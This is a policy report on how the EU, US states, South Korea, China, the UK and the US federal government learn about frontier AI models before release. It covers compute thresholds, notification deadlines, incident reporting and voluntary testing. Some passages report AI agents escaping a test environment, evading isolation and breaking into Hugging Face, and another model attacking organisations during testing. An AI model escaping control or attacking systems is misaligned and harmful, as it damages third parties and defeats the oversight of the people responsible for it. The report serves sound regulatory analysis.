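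A capability trigger that relied entirely on a developer's own tests would be particularly risky, because developers would decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The report cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that many companies left to make that decision may conclude they aren't covered.

The report gave reasons to doubt ordinary measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation could produce a highly influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by headcount. A threshold based on total size might also cover a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The objection about firms in other industries is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts only spending on advanced AI, so a bank with 100,000 employees and a small AI laboratory would stay outside it. The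 DeepSeek objection still applies to any developer that can build a powerful model for less than the spending threshold.

Much like Heim and Koessler, the report concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone and that it may work best as a first filter. It considered risk tests and measures of impact promising for safety policy but not yet ready, because experts had not agreed which tests to trust and a company that publishes its model's weights may not know how many people use the model. The report suggested that testing by the US and UK government institutes, and the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks, could help settle which tests to use.

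This approach supports the two-stage rule for advance notice. The report also recommended that governments be able to replace a measure entirely, as well as change its threshold. The EU AI Act already allows some of this, since officials can consider test results and user numbers alongside training compute.

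## What must developers tell the European Union, and when?

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP. For a large planned run, that deadline usually falls before training ends and can fall before it begins. This first notice contains little more than a compute figure. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also send a much fuller report on risks and safeguards around the time of release.

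The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2026. The duty covers companies anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU.

### Which models the duty covers

Developers must notify the European Union of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the legal text, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but its developer can contest this.

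In practice, a developer's duty to notify depends on compute. The Commission can add benchmarks or change the threshold through delegated acts. Until it does, its July 2025 guidelines list only two triggers: exceeding 10^25 FLOP, or modifying a model already covered so heavily that the result counts as a new one. The law itself is broader and covers high-impact capabilities however they are measured. The Commission's narrower reading makes the duty easier to follow, but a developer whose smaller model does very well in a hacking test has no clear duty to report it.

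The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change these rules. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no Omnibus amendment to Article 51 or 52 and still sets the threshold at 10^25, so no delegated act had changed the figure by then. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus banned systems that generate sexual content without consent and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

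### A timeline for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The two weeks begin when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever is earlier. The Commission's guidelines treat the outcome as known once a developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory introduction, explains that this is because large training runs take considerable planning and developers have to allocate computing resources in advance. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total compute before they start the main pre-training run.

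Suppose Halden decides on 15 January 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It will train at a steady rate from 1 March to 30 June, a total of 122 days, and release the model in Europe on 15 September. It will reach the threshold a third of the way through:

(10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^25)) × 122 days ≈ 41 days

| Date in 2027 | What happens at Halden | What follows under EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | It reserves chips and estimates 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | The two weeks begin |
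| 29 January | It is still preparing the data | Last day to notify |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | No further notice due |
| 10 April | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP | The presumption of high-impact capabilities takes effect |
| 30 June | Training ends | No further notice due |
| 15 September | It releases the model | If Halden has signed the Code, its report on the model is due by about now |

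Halden has to notify the Commission a month before training starts. Even if the two-week period began only on the day the model crossed the threshold, the deadline would be 24 April, more than two months before training ends. The Commission allows a 30% error in compute estimates, but the true total would still be above the threshold, between 2.1 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

A notice can also arrive after training has begun. The guidelines place the estimate before the run but set no minimum gap between them. If Halden finished its estimate on 28 February, it could notify as late as 14 March, with about 11% of the training done. It would have trouble defending that date if it had already reserved enough chips in January for the whole run, since the recital gives the allocation of chips as the reason developers can know early.

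The European deadline works better for late decisions than the quarterly reporting that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, because a developer has two weeks to report a new run at any time of year.

A developer whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute. If Halden planned a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decided in May to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the new total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Halden's two weeks to notify would start when it knew this in May. The same applies to updates after release.

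### What the notice contains

The developer has to show that its model has met or will meet the condition. The European Commission asks in particular for the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. Halden would report 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and explain how many chips it expects to use, for how long and at what utilisation. It would file the notice through EU SEND, the Commission's secure system for submitting documents.

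The guidelines do not call for the location of the chips, the security around the weights or the abilities Halden expects the model to have. Officials therefore learn early that a company is building a large model, and roughly how large. That is enough to schedule staff and arrange a meeting, but not to tell a hospital or power company what to prepare for. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, encourages informal cooperation during training, so officials may learn more from a willing company.

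### How a developer can contest the classification

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training techniques and expected use of tools. A developer that contests the classification may therefore tell the Commission far more than one that accepts it.

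Halden's best argument would be that its model will be well behind the leaders. Training it would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% of the estimated training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run as of September 2026. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, along with its benchmark scores. The argument should therefore become easier to make for models just above 10^25 FLOP as the frontier advances. This partly offsets the fixed threshold, but officials have to consider each model separately, and more models pass the threshold every year.

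Halden could not use its safeguards to claim an exemption. In the Commission's view, a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks after its developer has taken steps to reduce them, so those steps count only towards compliance.

The Commission would have to send Halden a draft decision and hear its response before rejecting its arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and Halden's duties would continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepted the arguments, those duties would end when it informed Halden. Halden would have to notify the Commission again if the relevant facts changed substantially.

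### Models that the Commission designates itself

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class without a notification, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page. A European Commission question-and-answer document also mentions capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

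This power could reach some of the models that a compute threshold misses. Tarn, the invented start-up, used only 6 × 10^24 FLOP for its distilled model, but the model passed a test of hacking ability. Tarn would have no duty to notify under the Commission's reading, yet the Commission could designate the model based on that result. Officials would first have to find out about the model, and some of the evidence, such as the number of users, would not exist until after release. The Act's scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts.

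Designation has different effects depending on whether the developer should have notified:

- **No duty to notify.** Tarn's extra obligations would begin when the Commission informed it of the decision. After six months it could ask for a reassessment, giving new reasons, and if the Commission refused to change its mind, Tarn could ask again six months later.
- **A missed notification.** If Halden had kept quiet about its model, its obligations would date from when the model met the condition, and the Commission could fine it for failing to notify.

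Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page explains how to file a notification but does not give the names or number of notified models. A public count would let outsiders compare notifications with Epoch AI's estimates of how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP. The two would not match exactly even if every company complied, because some models are not available in Europe and developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

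### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the AI Office two main documents. In its Safety and Security Framework, the company explains how it manages severe risks in general, and in a Model Report it applies that process to one model.

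The Model Report contains most of what the first notification leaves out. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch group that works on responsible AI, it covers the model's characteristics, the developer's assessment of systemic risks and the measures the developer took to reduce them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that signatories must complete the full risk-management process before releasing a model in the EU or making a significant update.

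According to ALLAI, developers must submit the Model Report before placing the model on the market. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes it as due before or at release. On either account, Halden's first notice would reach the Commission by 29 January, but it could wait until 14 September, one day before release, to submit its Model Report. For the seven and a half months in between, officials would have only a compute figure and whatever else Halden chose to share, unless a serious incident required a separate report. One day is too little time to read a long technical report, let alone repair software that the model could attack.

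Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta still has the same legal duties, including notification. Companies that don't sign the Code must explain to the AI Office how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about them. Signatories can expect officials to focus on whether they follow the Code, and the Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has kept its commitments.

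### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, developers were legally required to notify the Commission, but it could not punish them for failing to do so. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

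The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

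The Commission's main dispute with developers has since been over safety incidents, not missed notifications. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

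In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). They expected an announcement that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including those about compute. Compute is almost all that a notification contains, so an official who cannot check that figure has little else to examine. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began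 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Models in testing and models used only inside the company

The incidents also exposed a disagreement about when the Act applies. Euronews asked whether it covers models that escape from testing in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were disputing its scope. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

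The lawyers have a reasonable case. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially for the first time, and an agent breaking into someone's servers does not easily fit that description. The Commission has a stronger case if the company later releases the model, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything from the start of pre-training as one life cycle, and developers are expected to manage risks throughout it.

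The official's statement is also hard to reconcile with early notification, because a rule that doesn't yet apply can't require a developer to notify before training ends. The recital states that developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The official was therefore probably talking about the safety duties, not notification.

The rules leave a bigger gap for models that a company never intends to release. In its guidelines, the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market when the model is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If Halden used an unreleased model to decide which European customers could open an account, that would probably count. If its engineers used the model to write code for a product sold in Europe, the answer would depend on what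 "essential" means, which the guidelines do not define.

Halden could also use a model only for AI research at its American laboratory. The research exemption would probably cover the model, even at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the Commission might hear nothing while Halden's staff used it for a year to develop the next generation of models. If Halden then decided to sell it in Europe, it would first notify the Commission long after training had finished.

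## What do US states and other countries require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Unlike European law, none of these laws requires companies to notify officials of a large training run. They mostly require companies to publish documents, and the confidential reports that states receive cover incidents and the risks of models used internally. South Korea also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, China reviews AI services before the public can use them, and the United Kingdom tests models if their developers agree.

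| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Content | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | Deploying a model above 10^26 FLOP | The public | By deployment | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| California: internal-use summary | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
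| New York | Same thresholds | A new state office and the public | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Registration, safety framework, incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois: audits | Same thresholds | The public, the emergency agency and the Attorney General | Yearly from 2028 | Audit summary and redacted report | A public record of whether the company complied |
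| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | Ministry of Science and ICT | No fixed date in the Act | Results of risk management | Correction order, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before public launch | Security assessment, data sources, test questions | No launch until the filing is complete |
| United Kingdom | The developer's agreement | AI Security Institute | Usually before release | Access to the model | Findings go to the developer, which decides what to do |

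### Which developers California's law covers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This definition is clearer about reinforcement learning than the European guidelines, which don't list it separately. But it doesn't mention synthetic data, and Halden could argue that the compute it used to write its own training text doesn't count.

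A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training such a model, even if the compute used so far is far below the threshold. If Halden begins a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March, the law covers Halden from that day but doesn't require it to tell the state that training has begun.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the compute the company itself has used or intends to use. Under the European rule, the same company could become responsible for a new model if its fine-tuning used a third of the compute that trained the original.

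Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a test based on research spending instead. Under the revenue test, a start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold very little would face only the lighter duties.

Tarn, the hypothetical start-up whose distilled model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have no duties. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

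### What the public sees and what the state receives

Most of the documents SB 53 requires are public. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, review it every year, and post any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

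The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

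Halden could post its report on 15 September, minutes before its customers get access, giving state officials no more warning than anyone else. It could also remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it explained the kind of information it removed and kept the full version for five years.

The report can be due earlier if Halden releases the model in stages. Deployment includes giving a model to an outside organisation to use, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. Halden could therefore let independent testers examine the model in July without publishing anything. If it let hospitals use the model in August to find flaws in their own software, its report would probably be due then. That would matter for limited releases like those of Anthropic and OpenAI in spring 2026.

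Developers send two kinds of document to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). One is the incident report, and the other is a confidential summary of any assessment a large developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers file both through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An analysis by the California Legislature records that the bill originally included these assessments in the public disclosures, but late amendments removed them and required summaries to Cal OES instead.

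These summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to advance notice, because a company may use a model for months before selling it. They also cover models a company never intends to release, which the European rules may miss. But they describe risks the company has already assessed and don't have to list planned training runs. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses and communicates to the Office.

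Quarterly summaries can arrive too late to give notice before a release. Suppose Halden sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter, starts using its new model internally on 1 July and releases it on 15 September. The first summary to cover the model could arrive on 30 September, 15 days after the release.

It is also unclear who else the Office could warn. SB 53 expressly lets it pass incident reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, which the Office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. If a summary suggested that an unreleased model could attack power stations, the officials who read it would have no express authority under the Act to alert a federal cybersecurity agency.

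### Incidents that California might not hear about

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
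- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, Halden would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights if the theft hurt nobody. The legislative analysis shows that this was deliberate, since late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill in Congress described earlier, would cover a theft as soon as the developer knew about it.

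The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed the same weakness. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, explains that most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face.

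No deaths or injuries were reported, so only the category for deception could plausibly apply. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this one measured hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived the company itself and materially increased catastrophic risk. In September, Newsom ordered a review that would cover whether to add loss-of-control incidents like this one to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

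### How much California can verify

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examined the law's first year in a November 2026 report. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They argue that this approach suits a field where regulating too early may lock in bad policy and regulating too late may leave people exposed to harm.

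They call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, a way to ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They consider several basic questions unresolved, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the answers, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

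So far, California has relied much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's computing records, run its own tests or send in an auditor. A company that calculated its total training compute at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the Act's threshold, would file nothing, and no official would have a right under the Act to see the calculation. The law also sets no standard for the documents that companies do produce. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

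A company can, however, break the law by failing to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against deception and sabotage that OpenAI had not put in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

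This case is evidence in favor of publishing frameworks, because outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises. But it also suggests that a company can reduce its legal risk by writing a vague framework or promising less.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales. The European maximum is 3%, which is 600 times as much. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. If Birchwell, the invented new entrant, trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and had $200 million in revenue, it would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents but would face no civil penalty under the Act for failing to do so.

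California has begun to address the lack of outside checks. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors and create a state register of them. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes, although an audit may reduce a company's legal liability. In an order later that month, the governor asked a group of experts whether the state should also require independent organisations to verify companies' filings and work inside their laboratories.

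Under their recommendations, released on 18 November, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. For testing during training, an outside body would have to know that the run was taking place. These are still proposals, and SB 53 has not changed.

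### California's annual review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It accepted public comments for the first review until the end of May 2026. The department can only make recommendations to the Legislature, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold through a delegated act.

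The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that judgement is, and whether an outsider could check it. It must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

No existing measure does well on all these criteria. Outsiders struggle to check compute, and developers cannot know a model's capability score before training it. Revenue is easy to check if a company publishes its accounts, but it provides no information about a particular model. The department could recommend combining measures, though that would be more complicated.

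### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and rewrote much of it in 2026 through bill S.8828. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

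New York also requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. California has no such register, so its officials have to work out which companies should be sending them reports. But a register of companies doesn't show what each one is training. If Halden registered in January 2027, the office would know whom to contact but would have to ask about the run planned for March.

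Narayan suggests that New York could share its confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would need no new legislation and would spare each state from building its own system. Other states would learn what New York learned, but developers wouldn't have to report any earlier.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. It was the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Apart from the audits, the act closely mirrors the California and New York laws, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

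The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. The auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. They check whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examine its internal controls. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. A company that becomes a large developer after the duty begins has 90 days to hire an auditor.

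Unlike California, Illinois requires an outside auditor to check the company's account. But the auditor measures a company against the company's own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The auditor could confirm that Halden had run every test it promised, even if those tests were too easy. The audit also covers past conduct, so if Halden released a model in September 2027, its first audit report might not appear until well into 2028.

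The three laws reach beyond their states because they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says that this covers effectively every major developer in the world, and reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and designed a governance framework to fit all three laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the states may have deliberately coordinated their laws, with California providing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. Connecticut's approach is narrower, limited to internal risk-reporting channels and whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *United States*. A federal law such as the FRONTIER Act could still displace some of these rules.

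John Bailey defends the states' emphasis on disclosure in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason to keep particular safety tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for leaving out notice of training runs, since a company can report its plans without the state telling it how to build or test the model.

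### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties for the most powerful systems apply above a threshold of total training compute, which the government set by decree at 10^26 FLOP. A company with a system above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

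South Korea's Act requires a report to the government, and the requirement doesn't depend on the company's revenue. Birchwell would have to file if it operated there, although it wouldn't have to send California any internal-use summaries. But the report describes risk work the company has already done. The Act doesn't tie the report to the start of training or to release, and it leaves the details to the ministry.

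Enforcement is mild. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a failure, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

### China's filing procedure

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

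The company submits materials to the regulator's provincial office, including information about its training data, its own test results, and the keywords and questions it uses to screen for forbidden content. Officials review the materials and test the service before passing the case to the national level. The company waits for the outcome before it launches, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

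By the end of 2024, the Chinese regulator had listed 302 services. At about the same time, Epoch AI had counted only 24 models worldwide above 10^25 FLOP. The Chinese procedure therefore covers many services built on models trained with too little compute to meet any compute threshold. It would also cover Tarn's distilled model if Tarn offered it to the Chinese public.

China's filing requirement can also miss the most capable models. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and use it internally for a year without filing. Because much of the assessment concerns political and illegal content, a completed filing may contain little about whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon.

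### The United Kingdom's voluntary testing

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The institute has since operated through agreements with developers. The government gave it no statutory power to demand access to a model, and its agreements set no compute threshold above which a company must notify it.

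A developer that lets AISI test a model before release gives British officials much better information than a European compute estimate or a Californian transparency report would. For example, AISI's staff can try to make the model attack a simulated network and compare the result with those of earlier models. They can also look for problems that the developer missed, which the developer can then fix before release.

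The developer decides which models to submit, how early to submit them and how much access to give. If Halden gave AISI two weeks in August, the testers would have to choose which dangers to examine, and Halden could release the model in September whatever they found. Halden could also submit nothing without breaking any law, and AISI might then not test the model until after its release.

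## How does the US pre-release review work, and how voluntary is it?

US officials test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and no federal law requires developers to submit models for testing. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. A large developer can still legally refuse a review, but it now has reason to fear how the government might respond.

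### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 with the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

The 2024 agreements let the government examine each company's major new models both before and after public release. Some of the 40 assessments may have come after release, so the total doesn't show how often officials examined a model before release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. They also did not include every frontier developer.

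If Halden signed such an agreement, CAISI would learn about Halden's new model when the two sides arranged access, probably in July or August. CAISI might hear nothing about the training run that began in March.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, who would act through NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

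Section 3(a) calls for a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. This puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products, which Ropes & Gray call a significant choice. The order sets no threshold for compute or revenue, so Halden could not work out before training whether its model would qualify. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition.

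Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered model, give officials access to a covered model, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The first option could give the government the earliest notice, since Halden could ask in May about a partly trained model, but Halden could also wait until training had finished.

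Under the order, the access period covers up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. This is often misreported. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before public release, while IAPS, a think tank, describes it correctly.

Suppose Halden plans to give its model to trusted partners on 15 August and to everyone else on 15 September. Under the order, government access could begin on 16 July, 30 days before the partners get the model. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would begin on 16 August, the day after the partners got the model.

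The order sets no minimum for either stage. Halden could give officials access to the model for two days, then give its partners access for another two before the public launch. An unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 2 describes how the government could use the extra time. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

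Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for an AI model. But section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company that thought the review had become compulsory would have to challenge it under another law.

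The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It also pointed out that a government store of sensitive details about these models could attract attackers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

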